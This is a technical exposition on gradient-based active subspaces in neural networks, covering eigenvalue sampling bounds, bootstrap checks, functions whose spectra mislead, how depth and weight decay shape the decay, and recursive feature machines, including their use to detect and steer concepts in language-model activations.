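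The first direction held 99.8% of the eigenvalue sum, so the eigenvalues alone would suggest keeping only that one. However, adding the other 16 directions reduced the prediction error fourteenfold. A Gaussian process was fitted to the first n active variables for every n from 1 to 17, using 200 points for training and 199 for validation. The root-mean-square error was 0.58 MeV with one direction and 0.04 MeV with all 17.

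The two results are compatible because eigenvalues are mean squares. For a nearly linear function of independent, standardised inputs, the sum of the eigenvalues is close to the variance of the output. Omitting 0.2% of the variance therefore gives an error of √0.002, or about 4.5%, of the output's standard deviation. That would be barely noticeable on a plot but could be far too much for precise predictions. Relative to the mean energy of −76.38 MeV, the one-direction error is 0.76%, as the study's conclusions state. (The main text gives 0.05%, which matches the error for 17 directions.) Dividing by the mean does not show how much of the variation the direction explains, so dividing by the standard deviation is better for a plot.

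Plies and colleagues also plotted the energy against each of the first four active variables and saw a weaker trend against the second. Because the second eigenvalue is so small, this trend is more likely to come from correlation between the first two active variables than from the effect of the second. A better check is to subtract the fitted one-direction curve and plot what remains against the second variable.

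If the goal is only prediction, it may be unnecessary to discard any directions. The same study fitted the energy of calcium-48 as a function of four constants. For one type of Gaussian process, rotating the inputs onto the eigenvectors of C and keeping all four directions cut the validation error from 67.99 to 0.59 MeV.

Held-out error depends on the fitted surface as well as the directions. Plies and colleagues first made their Gaussian process pass almost exactly through every training point, despite the scatter from the inactive variables, and it overfitted badly. They solved the problem by having it estimate the amount of scatter.

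The differential equation with 100 inputs in Constantine and colleagues' original paper is a more striking case. They solved it for coefficients that varied either smoothly or roughly across space:

| Coefficients | Second singular value, relative to first | Error, 1 direction | Error, 3 directions | Error, 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.0010 | 17.8% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Rough | 0.0055 | 0.79% | 0.76% | 0.66% |

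The errors are average relative errors at 300 test points. The eigenvalues decayed faster in the smooth case, but its error was over twenty times larger. The one-direction surface was fitted to only five points, and C does not measure the fitting error. Constantine and colleagues concentrated on one and two directions because adding more brought little improvement in either case.

The analyst can evaluate a trained network at as many points as the fit requires. A sensible procedure is to compute the held-out share of variance explained for n = 1 and n = 2 directions, and to use the gaps between eigenvalues to judge whether those directions are stable. If two directions leave too much variance unexplained, a flat plot cannot represent the model adequately.

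### How many gradients to compute

The eigenvalues of Ĉ differ from those of C because Ĉ averages a finite sample of N gradients. Constantine and Gleich bound the difference, assuming independent samples and a gradient no longer than L anywhere. The probability that the k-th eigenvalue comes out too low by a fraction ε or more is at most

k exp(−Nλₖ²ε² / (4λ₁L²)),

and the probability that it comes out too high by that fraction is at most

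(m − k + 1) exp(−Nλₖε² / (4L²)).

The number of inputs m appears only in front of the exponential, so the required N grows with the logarithm of m. Small eigenvalues need many more gradients. For a given relative accuracy, N grows with the square of λ₁/λₖ, so an eigenvalue a tenth as large as the first may need a hundred times as many.

These bounds are conservative. For the two relu units with their unused third input, L² = 2, and the bounds give a sample size of about 8,900 gradients for estimating the second eigenvalue within 20% with 95% probability. A direct calculation of the sampling error shows that about 100 are enough.

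For practical use, Constantine and Gleich suggest

N = αk log m,

where k is the number of eigenvalues to examine, α is between 2 and 10, and the logarithm is natural. A one- or two-dimensional plot needs k = 3, so that the gap after the second eigenvalue is visible. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the rule gives 40 to 200 gradients. For a colour image with 150,528 inputs, it gives 72 to 358.

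The rule can fail badly if many directions matter. The function ½(x₁² + … + x₁₀₀²) with standard normal inputs has 100 eigenvalues, all equal to 1. Estimates from 100 gradients would range from nearly 0 to nearly 4, so a plot would show a convincing decay even though the true eigenvalues are equal. With 10,000 gradients, the estimates would lie between about 0.8 and 1.2. Gradients of a small network take little compute, so it makes sense to use far more than the rule suggests, and to double N to see whether the decay flattens.

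### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates sampling error from the gradients already computed. Constantine and Gleich's version works as follows:

1. Compute Ĉ from the N gradients, and keep its eigenvalues and leading eigenvectors.
2. Draw N gradients at random from the original N, with replacement. Some will appear more than once, and about 37% will not appear at all.
3. Compute the matrix, eigenvalues and eigenvectors from this new set.
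4. Record the eigenvalues, and the distance between the new active subspace and the original one for each n of interest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 between 100 and 10,000 times.
6. Plot the range of each eigenvalue, and look for a gap between one range and the next.

Constantine and Gleich use the full range of the bootstrap estimates, which can only widen with more repetitions. The solar-cell study uses the middle 99%, which does not have this drawback. Both avoid the term "confidence intervals" because the estimates are biased, though the bias shrinks as N increases.

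For the two relu units and 100 gradients, sampling theory gives 99% ranges of roughly 0.56 to 0.94 for the first eigenvalue and 0.19 to 0.31 for the second. These ranges are well separated, and the estimated first direction is typically off by about 4 degrees. A bootstrap should give similar figures. If the recorded distances are close to 1, the sample does not determine the subspace, regardless of the eigenvalues.

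In Constantine and Gleich's tests on quadratic functions of ten inputs, 28 gradients were enough to estimate the first six eigenvalues well, and the gaps were clear in the two functions that had them. The ranges of the first two eigenvalues did not overlap for the differential equation with 100 inputs. Raising α from 2 to 10 narrowed the ranges and reduced the estimated error in the subspace. The bootstrap worked poorly with coarse finite differences, and its estimates of the subspace error were strongly biased. Every repetition reuses the same inaccurate gradients, so resampling cannot reveal their shared error.

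It also cannot reveal a direction that all the sampled gradients missed. Near-copies, such as shifted versions of the same photograph or neighbouring frames of a video, make the sample seem larger than it is. Resampling whole groups of related inputs avoids this problem.

The bootstrap also keeps the network's weights fixed. Narrow ranges show that other inputs from the same distribution would give similar eigenvalues for this network, but they do not cover variation between training runs. The analyst can measure that variation only by retraining the network.

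## Functions whose eigenvalues mislead

A plot of eigenvalues can be exact and still give the wrong idea of a function. The examples below have formulas simple enough to work out the gradient matrix C by hand, so sampling error does not affect them except where noted. Their inputs are independent standard normal variables unless stated otherwise.

### A flat spectrum and one curved coordinate

The earlier example of equal eigenvalues, f = ‖x‖²/2, has gradient x, so C is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues are also equal for any smooth function h(‖x‖) of the distance from the origin, because C is then the identity multiplied by E[h′(‖x‖)²]/m, where m is the number of inputs.

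With ten inputs, the best plot of this function against a single direction explains 10% of the variance, but a plot against the radius ‖x‖ puts every point on one curve. A flat spectrum is therefore not evidence that a function is complicated.

A function with a flat spectrum can still have a useful linear reduction, though not an exact one. For example, x₁ + a sin(100x₂), with a = √2/100, has two eigenvalues of 1, but x₁ alone explains 99.99% of its variance.

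### A leading direction that follows a ripple

A slightly larger ripple takes over the first eigenvector. For f = x₁ + 0.1 sin(100x₂), the gradient is (1, 10 cos(100x₂)), and C is diagonal to any precision that matters:

| Direction | Eigenvalue | Share of eigenvalue sum | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 50 | 98% | 0.5% |
| x₁ | 1 | 2% | 99.5% |

A summary plot against the first active variable, x₂, shows no visible pattern, while in a plot against x₁ the points form a thin band around a straight line. The mean squared slope of a sine wave with frequency b is b² times its variance, so here C overweights the ripple by a factor of 10,000 relative to the linear term.

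Constantine, Eftekhari and colleagues (2016), in *A near-stationary subspace for ridge approximation*, give a similar example, 5x₁ + sin(10πx₂). Keeping only the leading direction, x₂, gives a mean squared error of 25, compared with 0.5 for keeping only x₁. (They print the larger eigenvalue as 526.4, but the exact value is 50π², about 493.5.) They also found that an optimiser started at the leading eigenvector is unlikely to find the better direction. Turning the axis by two degrees averages away most of the sine term and captures almost none of the x₁ term, so the error rises at first whichever way the axis turns.

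Steep slopes can mislead without any oscillation. Yue and Ökten (2025), in *Global Activity Scores*, revisit a function by Sobol' and Kucherenko with four inputs uniform between 0 and 1. With uᵢ = xᵢ − ½, it is

u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + 50u₁u₂⁵.

Counting their interaction, the first two inputs contribute equally to the variance. The second has a larger mean squared slope, 3.26 compared with 1.22, because the fifth power is steep near the ends of the range of x₂.

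### Comparing slopes with variances

Variance-based indices expose both problems. The first-order Sobol' index used for the solar cell counts the variance due to one input alone. The total index also counts that input's interactions with the others:

Tᵢ = E[(f(x) − f(x′))²] / (2 Var(f)),

where x′ is x with its i-th input drawn afresh. An analyst can estimate all m total indices from N random inputs with (m + 1)N evaluations and no gradients. For the ripple function, they are 0.995 for x₁ and 0.005 for x₂.

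The corresponding gradient-based measure is the score that Constantine and Diaz use to rank inputs, which they call the activity score. For input i and the first n directions, it is

αᵢ(n) = λ₁wᵢ₁² + … + λₙwᵢₙ²,

where wᵢⱼ is the i-th entry of the j-th eigenvector. With all m directions, this is the i-th diagonal entry of C. Activity scores don't correct for the ripple, since they use the same slopes: with n = 1, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 50. They are useful as one side of a comparison. Holding the other inputs fixed and applying the Poincaré inequality to xᵢ gives, for standard normal inputs,

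Tᵢ ≤ αᵢ(m) / Var(f).

The two sides are equal if f is linear in xᵢ. For x₂ in the ripple function, the right side is 10,000 times the left. A ratio this large suggests that the slopes along an input contribute little to the variation in the output.

The same test works for directions. Standard normal inputs remain independent after a rotation, so one can compute a total index for each active variable and use it to reorder the eigenvectors. For correlated data, the share of variance explained on held-out data is a better guide.

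Another option is to measure slopes over longer distances. *The Global Active Subspace Method* (2023) replaces gradients with average finite differences. Each entry of the new "gradient" is the slope between two random values of one input, with the others fixed. Yue and Ökten derive scores for the inputs from the resulting matrix. For the ripple function, the method lowers the entry for x₂ from 50 to 0.88, just below the 1 for x₁. The order is now right, but x₂ still looks nearly as important as x₁.

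Long differences help more when a model's output is noisy. In one test, Yue and Ökten added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a ten-input function and estimated derivatives with a step of 0.001. The noise alone adds 2 × 0.1²/0.001² = 20,000 to each input's mean squared slope, whose true value is only about 108 for the steepest input. The ordinary activity scores failed to identify the important inputs. The scores from long differences ranked the inputs in almost the same way as the total Sobol' indices, although they too got worse when the noise was ten times larger. Backpropagation through a fixed network avoids this noise, but finite differences computed from queries to a remote model may not.

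### A switch between two directions

Let f = x₁ when x₃ is positive and f = x₂ otherwise. On either side of the switch, f depends on one input. The gradient is (1, 0, 0) half the time and (0, 1, 0) the other half, so

C = diag(½, ½, 0).

The input x₃ determines which of the other two inputs affects f, and its total Sobol' index is 0.5, but this matrix is also consistent with a function that does not depend on x₃. The gradient does not capture the effect of x₃ because f jumps at x₃ = 0 and is flat along x₃ everywhere else. The error bound fails for the same reason. The discarded eigenvalue is zero, so the bound is zero, but x₁ and x₂ together explain only half of the variance. The bound relies on the Poincaré inequality, which does not apply to functions with jumps.

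A relu network is continuous, so it can only approximate the jump with a steep ramp. Suppose the weight on x₁ rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x₃ crosses an interval of width w centred on zero, while the weight on x₂ falls from 1 to 0. The eigenvalues depend heavily on w:

| Width of the switch | Eigenvalue along x₃ | Other two eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a jump) | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 79.8 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
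| 0.1 | 7.98 | 0.50 and 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 and 0.37 |

For every positive width in the table, the first eigenvector points along x₃, but a plot of the output against x₃ alone explains none of the variance because the average output is zero at every value of x₃. This input affects the output only in combination with the other two. With w = 0.1, the first two eigenvectors together explain about half of the variance.

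The narrow switch is also hard to sample. At w = 0.01, only 0.4% of inputs fall on the ramp. A sample of 100 gradients misses it two times out of three, and the estimated eigenvalue along x₃ is then zero. A single gradient from the ramp raises the estimate to about 200 on average, but the true value is 80.

### Gradient matrices by region

Splitting the inputs at x₃ = 0 recovers the simple structure of the original switch. The gradient matrix is diag(1, 0, 0) on one side and diag(0, 1, 0) on the other. In general, if region k contains a fraction pₖ of the inputs and has gradient matrix Cₖ, then

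C = p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + …

The analyst can therefore sort the existing gradients by region and average each group separately, without computing any new ones.

*xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) builds a prediction method for tabular data on regional matrices. The method fits a kernel model to a subsample, computes its gradient matrix, and splits the data at the median along the top eigenvector. It repeats this until the groups are small enough, typically at most 60,000 points, then trains a separate model on each. The paper's test function depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. A single gradient matrix shows all seven inputs as relevant. The method split on x₀ first and then found the right three inputs on each side. We would expect that first split from the table above, since a continuous model of a jump is steep across it.

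Beaglehole and colleagues train a new model in each region. In their data on New York taxi tips, pickup location was important in one regional model and less so in another. Such differences may partly come from fitting each model separately. Regional matrices computed from one fixed network avoid this problem.

*A local approach to parameter space reduction for regression and classification tasks* (Romor, Tezzele and Rozza, 2021) clusters the inputs into regions using a distance that gives more weight to directions with larger eigenvalues. Splitting a region while keeping the same number of directions never raises the error bound, because each part gets its own best directions, but the actual error can still rise. In the paper's counterexample, f is nearly linear in x₁ except in a narrow strip, where it has a tiny, rapid ripple along x₂. If the strip becomes its own region, its leading direction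 points along the ripple. Held-out error is therefore a safer criterion for splitting than the eigenvalues.

Splitting the inputs into regions also reveals the structure of ‖x‖²/2. For inputs spread around a point x₀ with standard deviation δ in every direction, C = x₀x₀ᵀ + δ²I. If x₀ is 3 units from the origin and δ = 0.3, the first eigenvalue is 9.09 and the rest are 0.09. The leading direction points outward from the origin, so it differs from one region to the next. No finite set of regions therefore describes the function exactly.

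For functions whose directions turn gradually like this, Kokot, Hemmady and colleagues (2026), in *Local EGOP for Continuous Index Learning*, compute a gradient matrix around each point of interest. They weight nearby gradients most heavily, use the matrix to redefine which points count as near, and repeat. The neighbourhood becomes longer in directions where the function is flat and narrower where it is steep. Their method estimates gradients from noisy data, but an analyst with a trained network could compute them exactly.

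### How often global and local rankings disagree

One of the functions Zou and Lewis (2025) study in *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations* is exp(0.7x₁²x₂ + 0.3x₂), with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. They judged its second eigenvalue negligible, which would usually be taken to mean that one direction is enough. Activity scores over the whole square rank x₂ slightly above x₁, but when Zou and Lewis divided the square into 10,000 smaller ones, x₁ ranked first in 2,187 of them. The gradient formula shows that x₁ has the steeper slope on 21.9% of the square, so this result is not sampling error.

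The disagreement was much greater for a model of two competing types of tumour cell. The model has six parameters, each between 0 and 1, and its output is the total tumour volume added up over 56 days. Zou and Lewis divided the parameter space into 262,144 regions and ranked the parameters in each by activity score. They found 306 of the 720 possible rankings. The global ranking was the 53rd most common and held in 1,526 regions, or 0.6%. It put the growth rate of one cell type first, but that parameter came last in five of the ten most common local rankings. Its global score came mostly from the part of the space where growth rates are small.

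Morris screening, which averages finite differences, gave 305 local rankings, and Sobol' indices gave all 720. Changing the sensitivity measure therefore does not remove the problem. Some of the variety in rankings may come from estimation error, since Zou and Lewis used only ten sample points per region for the activity scores, and near-ties can easily change order.

In one central region, a quadratic in one local active variable (three coefficients) predicted more accurately than a cubic in five global active variables (56 coefficients). Zou and Lewis recommend mapping the distance between each region's active subspace and the global one to find where the global directions are reliable. Palar and colleagues likewise advise combining global sensitivity analysis with local diagnostics.

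### Curved coordinates

If the local directions change smoothly, a single curved coordinate may replace many regional plots. A coordinate u(x) captures f locally if ∇f is parallel to ∇u at every input. For f(x) = ‖x‖²/2, the radius ‖x‖ works because both gradients point outward from the origin. When no coordinate fits exactly, one can choose the u that minimises the average squared length of the component of ∇f perpendicular to ∇u. If u must be linear, the solution is the first active variable.

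Romor and colleagues name kernel-based active subspaces, nonlinear level-set learning and active manifolds as the most promising curved methods. With any such method, one curved coordinate u is always enough, because u = f satisfies the condition perfectly, but that choice explains nothing. A curved reduction is informative only if u is simpler than the model, as a radius or a ratio of two inputs would be. For a plot, it makes sense to try a few coordinates that have a meaning in the application before fitting a flexible one.

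### What a small tail guarantees

The sum of the discarded eigenvalues still bounds the mean squared error if the function has no jumps, the input distribution is known and its Poincaré constant K is moderate. Widely separated clusters of inputs can make K very large. To judge a plot, one should compare K times this sum with the variance of the output, not with the sum of all the eigenvalues.

For x₁ + 0.1 sin(100x₂), keeping only x₂ discards an eigenvalue of 1, which is 2% of the eigenvalue sum. But x₁ accounts for 99.5% of the output's variance, so the plot is almost useless, as the bound allows. If the discarded sum were 0.05 and K were 1, with the same output variance, the bound would guarantee that the plot explains at least 95% of the variance.

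A small sum of discarded eigenvalues is good evidence only if the sampled gradients include some from the steep regions. With the switch of width 0.01, the sum for a plot against x₁ and x₂ would be exactly zero in most samples of 100 gradients. Checking the plot against held-out outputs would reveal the mistake, because it would leave about half of their variance unexplained.

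## Checking whether training or architecture produced the decay

The eigenvalues of C describe a fitted model, but they can fall steeply for reasons unrelated to the data, and even an untrained network can have a large spectral gap. One example is a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases and independent random weights with mean zero. Since relu(t) = t/2 + |t|/2, its output is a linear function plus a symmetric one. For standard normal inputs, the linear part contributes on average half of the eigenvalue sum, all along one direction, while the symmetric part spreads the other half over every direction. With 20 inputs, the first eigenvalue is therefore about half of the total, and the second is usually less than a tenth. A summary plot against the first direction would explain about 73% of the untrained network's output variance.

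Training can add further decay, through the penalty on the weights, the optimiser or a shortage of data.

### Linear layers and weight decay

In the March 2025 revision of their paper, Parkinson and colleagues study networks with several linear layers before a single relu layer:

f(x) = aᵀ relu(W_{L−1} ⋯ W₂W₁x + b) + c.

The linear layers multiply out to one matrix W, so if they are wide enough, adding more of them does not change which functions the network can represent. It does change which function training prefers. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, adds a multiple of

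(1/L)(‖a‖² + ‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_{L−1}‖²)

to the loss, where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Many sets of layers give the same product W. For the cheapest set, the penalty equals

(1/L)‖a‖² + ((L−1)/L) Σₖ sₖ^q, with q = 2/(L−1),

where the sₖ are the singular values of W. When L = 2, there is only one matrix before the relu, and the sum is the ordinary sum of squared weights (the penalty on U in the radial basis network has the same form). As L grows, q approaches 0, each non-zero singular value contributes nearly 1, and the sum approaches the rank of W.

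The table compares two matrices with the same sum of squared weights. One has singular values of 1 and 1, and the other has √2 and 0.

| L | q | Σ sₖ^q for (1, 1) | Σ sₖ^q for (√2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 2 | 1.09 |

To compare functions instead of matrices, Parkinson and colleagues define R_L(f) as the smallest penalty at which an L-layer network can represent f. For a function of index rank r, they prove that

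R₂(f)^(2/L) ≤ R_L(f) ≤ r^((L−2)/L) R₂(f)^(2/L).

As L tends to infinity, R_L(f) tends to the index rank itself.

Their bound on the effective index rank follows from this. Let I_s be the smallest R₂ of any function that passes through all the training points and has index rank at most s. If a network fits the points at the lowest possible R_L, the number of directions with a root-mean-square slope above ε is at most

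s (I_s / (εs))^(2/L), rounded down,

for every choice of s. Suppose there are 20 inputs, a two-direction function with R₂ = 10 fits the data, and ε = 0.1. With s = 2, the bound is 100 directions for L = 2, which is uninformative, but 14 for L = 4, 4 for L = 9 and 2 for L = 20.

### A one-direction fit to two-direction data

The bound holds for any training data, including data from a function that depends on more directions than the fit. Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with 32 points from relu(x₁) − relu(x₂), which has index rank 2 and R₂ = 2. They found a function of one linear combination of the inputs that passes through all 32 points. Its estimated R₂ is about 287.5, because points close together along the single direction can have different outputs, and the function has to bend sharply to fit them.

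With L = 2, the two-direction function has a far smaller weight-decay penalty. By the inequalities above, its penalty is at most 2 at any depth, while the penalty for the one-direction function is exactly 287.5^(2/L), which is 3.5 for L = 9 but 1.95 for L = 17. From 17 layers onwards, weight decay therefore favours the one-direction function over the true two-direction function. This mistake would be visible on held-out points but not on the training points.

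The opposite mistake is also possible, because a shallow network can show a second direction that isn't needed to fit the data. Suppose the output is 0 at the origin and 1 at the two points (±cos φ, sin φ), with φ = 20°. The function |x₁|/cos φ fits all three points and depends on one direction, but its R₂ is 2.13. For L = 2, the fit with the lowest R₂ is a sum of two relu units, with R₂ = 2 and index rank 2. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions from the origin, the eigenvalues of this fit are 0.69 and 0.14.

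### Recovered rank in ordinary training

These results concern the lowest possible penalty, which an optimiser may not reach. Parkinson and colleagues therefore trained networks on targets of known rank. Each target was a sum of 21 relu units, and the sum depended on exactly 1, 2 or 5 directions in a 20-dimensional input space. The inputs were uniform between −½ and ½, and the label noise had a standard deviation of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The training sets had between 64 and 2,048 points.

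The hidden layers were 1,000 units wide. Each network was trained with Adam for 60,000 epochs with weight decay, then for 100 without it. The depth (L from 3 to 9) and the strength of the weight decay (10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵) were chosen using a separate validation set. The comparison networks had L = 2 and the same three options for weight decay. For each network, C was computed at 2,048 test inputs, and the directions with a root-mean-square slope above 0.001 were counted.

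No network had fewer directions than its target, but many had more, with counts between the true rank and 20. With a little label noise and a well-chosen depth, the count almost always matched the true rank. The trailing singular values were often many orders of magnitude smaller with linear layers than without. The networks with linear layers also had leading eigenvectors closer to the true subspace and lower test error, even on inputs from a range twice as wide. The preference for low rank therefore helped in these experiments. But the same data gave steep or shallow decay depending on the architecture, so steepness alone does not measure the rank of the target.

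Training with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam made the drop on one-direction targets less sharp, and Parkinson and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.001 to 0.5. Deep networks with a ReLU after every layer showed no marked drop on one-direction data and did not generalise better than shallow ones.

*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) reports a different result for relu networks with two to five layers. The targets depended on five of 20 directions, and at every depth the first-layer weights acquired the target's low rank, more clearly with 8,192 training points than with 2,048. Since C = WᵀAW for these networks, low-rank first-layer weights imply a low-rank C. The two studies differed in network width, training settings and target rank, so it would be unwise to predict the decay from the type of network alone.

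### Early training and scarce data

Two other effects can concentrate C without any linear layers. The first comes from the starting weights. When they are small and the activation function is smooth, all hidden units have nearly the same slope, so the initial gradient of the loss with respect to the first-layer weights is close to a matrix of rank K, where K is the number of outputs.

In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) prove that training a two-layer network with whitened inputs and a fixed output layer changes the first-layer weights mainly within a subspace of 2K input directions, where K is the number of outputs. The starting weights and the first gradient determine this subspace. A regression network with one output has two such directions, so training could cause a drop after the second eigenvalue, and the scale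 of the starting weights could set the height of the remaining tail. In their experiments with 32 inputs and four classes, weight changes were less concentrated in the subspace for ReLU and its variants than for smooth activations.

The second effect arises when data are scarce for the network's capacity. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, show that the gradient at a training point xᵢ can then line up with xᵢ itself. If the alignment is exact, the gradient at xᵢ is cᵢxᵢ for some number cᵢ, and averaging over the training points gives

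C = (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ² xᵢxᵢᵀ.

This is a weighted principal component analysis of the inputs without mean subtraction. Its eigenvalues partly describe how the inputs are spread, which an analyst could mistake for structure in the output. An analyst can check for this by comparing the leading eigenvectors of C with those of the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ. Alignment weakened with more data augmentation on a set of handwritten digits, and strengthened with network capacity on CIFAR-10.

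### First-layer weights and the gradient matrix

Because C = WᵀAW, the first-layer weights and the gradient matrix C are related in every network. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) propose a much closer relation, in which training makes WᵀW proportional to C. The proportionality would be exact if A were a multiple of the identity. They propose the same relation for deeper layers, with gradients taken with respect to each layer's input.

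They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. At each layer, they subtracted the starting weights from the trained ones and then compared the two matrices. The median correlation was above 0.85, and the trained weights resembled C more than they resembled the starting weights. For four tasks on photographs of faces, the first-layer correlations were between 0.970 and 0.998.

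One of their examples shows why C describes the model and not the task. A network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy had large diagonal entries of C at the pixels around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with one person's lips lowered accuracy by 3.66%, whereas replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%.

Beaglehole and Mitliagkas (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, attribute the correlation to how gradient descent changes the weights. Later work has disputed how general the relation is and which power of C it involves. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses the square root of C. Tansley and colleagues prove that the right power is 1/L for networks with L linear layers and no activation function. Their proof starts from balanced layers, which have the same singular values s. The whole network then has singular values s^L, C has eigenvalues s^(2L), and WᵀW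 has eigenvalues s², the L-th root of those of C. Weight decay brings unbalanced layers into balance over time. With five layers, a ratio of 100,000 between two eigenvalues of C corresponds to a ratio of only 10 in WᵀW, so reading the decay of C's eigenvalues directly from the weights would understate it.

For nonlinear networks, the relation can fail completely. Tansley and colleagues give the counterexample relu(x₁) + relu(x₂). Its two units have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so WᵀW is the identity. C has off-diagonal entries of 1/4, so no power of C is proportional to WᵀW.

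The usual similarity scores do not detect this failure. With each matrix flattened into a vector, the cosine similarity between WᵀW and C is 0.89, and between WᵀW and the square root of C it is 0.97. The Pearson correlation between WᵀW and C is exactly 1, because each matrix has only two distinct entries. A high score should also be compared with the score before training. In one experiment by Tansley and colleagues with five linear layers, the cosine similarity was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000 afterwards.

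Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive an alternative from weight decay. Once training has converged, the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, so λW + ∂ℒ/∂W = 0, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/λ) × the average of (∇ₓℓ)xᵀ,

where ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss at one training point with respect to the input. On image classifiers, this formula generally matched the converged weights better than C did, but it matched poorly for most of training.

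They also constructed a case in which C and the weights almost completely disagree. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and nearly all inputs are at the point (1, 1, 0, 0). The gradient there is 0.02 × (1, 1, 0, 0), so C points along x₁ and x₂. To fit the few remaining inputs, the network must learn the much larger term x₃x₄, which accounts for most of the weights. The cosine similarity between C and WᵀW was below 0.068. C is still correct for this input distribution, so the weights are not a safe substitute for it.

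### Recursive feature machines

Radhakrishnan and colleagues turned the proposed relation into a training method for kernel models, the recursive feature machine. It measures the distance between inputs x and z as √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) and works as follows:

1. Set M to the identity.
2. Fit a kernel regression that uses this distance.
3. Compute the fitted model's gradient matrix C, and set M equal to it.
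4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times.

On the 121 tabular tasks, the method averaged 85.37% accuracy, against 83.76% for the same type of kernel without step 3 and 79.37% for neural networks. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced C with their own formula, accuracy was about the same (85.22% against 85.10% in their runs), so good predictions do not show that C is the only matrix that would work.

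The repetition can also steepen the eigenvalues. Consider a linear version with two outputs, x₁ and 0.2x₂, uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and unlimited data. The sum of the two outputs' gradient matrices has true eigenvalues of 1 and 0.04. If the fit has a ridge penalty of strength 0.02, it multiplies the true slope along input i by mᵢ/(mᵢ + 0.02), where mᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of M. The first eigenvalue stays near 0.96, but the second depends on how step 3 updates M:

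| Fit | Second eigenvalue of C, if M = C | Second eigenvalue of C, if M = √C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.032 |

With M = C, the ratio of the two eigenvalues grows from 25 to about 1,000 by the fifth fit, and the second direction eventually disappears, even though the second output depends only on that direction. With M = √C, the ratio settles at about 30. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) gives the square root as the common choice.

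More data would not prevent this loss, since the example already assumes unlimited data. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* that, for a similar linear model with d inputs and n samples, M stays close to its infinite-data counterpart at every iteration, with an error that shrinks as √(d/n). The eigenvalues are therefore worth reporting after the first fit as well as the last.

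### Directions in the activations of language models

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, apply recursive feature machines to the activations of language models, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They take prompts labelled by whether they contain a concept, such as harmful content, and record each layer's activations at the last token of every prompt. They then train a recursive feature machine to predict the labels from these activations and use the leading eigenvectors of its gradient matrix as directions for the concept. Projecting new activations onto these directions helps to detect the concept, and adding a multiple of the first eigenvector to the activations steers the model's output towards it.

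The detection tests used four hallucination tasks and Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model. Using only the best single layer, the recursive feature machine beat the better of linear and logistic regression by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on three tasks. Two of those margins were smaller than the reported variation between data splits. Logistic regression won on the fourth task by 1.2 points.

Later papers use the direction as one method among several. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) and *HarmThoughts* (2026) include it alongside logistic regression and the difference between the mean activations of the two groups. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) adds principal components and linear regression, and uses a correlation to choose the eigenvector's sign, which is otherwise arbitrary. *Catching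 rationalization in the act* (2026) uses the fitted machine itself as a nonlinear detector of motivated reasoning.

In all these applications, C is the gradient matrix of the small model fitted to the activations, not of the language model, so its eigenvalues may decay because of the fitting. *Aggregate and conquer* uses as few as 64 labelled prompts, in which case at most 64 of the thousands of eigenvalues can be non-zero. Steering provides separate evidence, because a change in the output shows that the language model itself responds to the direction, but it does not show that one direction captures the whole concept.

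### Projection layers that fix the number of directions

The architecture of some networks limits the number of input directions they can use. In the deep active-subspace method, the first layer projects the inputs onto n orthogonal directions and is trained by backpropagation with the rest of the network. The method needs no gradients of the simulation that the network imitates. Edeling (2023) extends and tests this method in *On the deep active-subspace method*, where an ordinary first layer without the orthogonality constraint performed equally well.

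A drop to zero after the n-th eigenvalue only reflects the analyst's choice of n. Comparing held-out error across networks with different n shows how many directions are needed. If the error stops falling at n = 3, three directions are enough for that architecture and dataset.

### Control runs

The following runs help to separate the effect of the data from the other causes of decay:

1. Compute C for the untrained network at the same inputs.
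2. Shuffle the training targets among the inputs and train again.
3. Train on the real data from several random starts.
4. Repeat with weight decay turned off and at several strengths.
5. Keep the real inputs, generate targets of known rank, and train on those.

The networks' outputs may differ greatly in scale, so it helps to divide each set of eigenvalues by the variance of that network's output.

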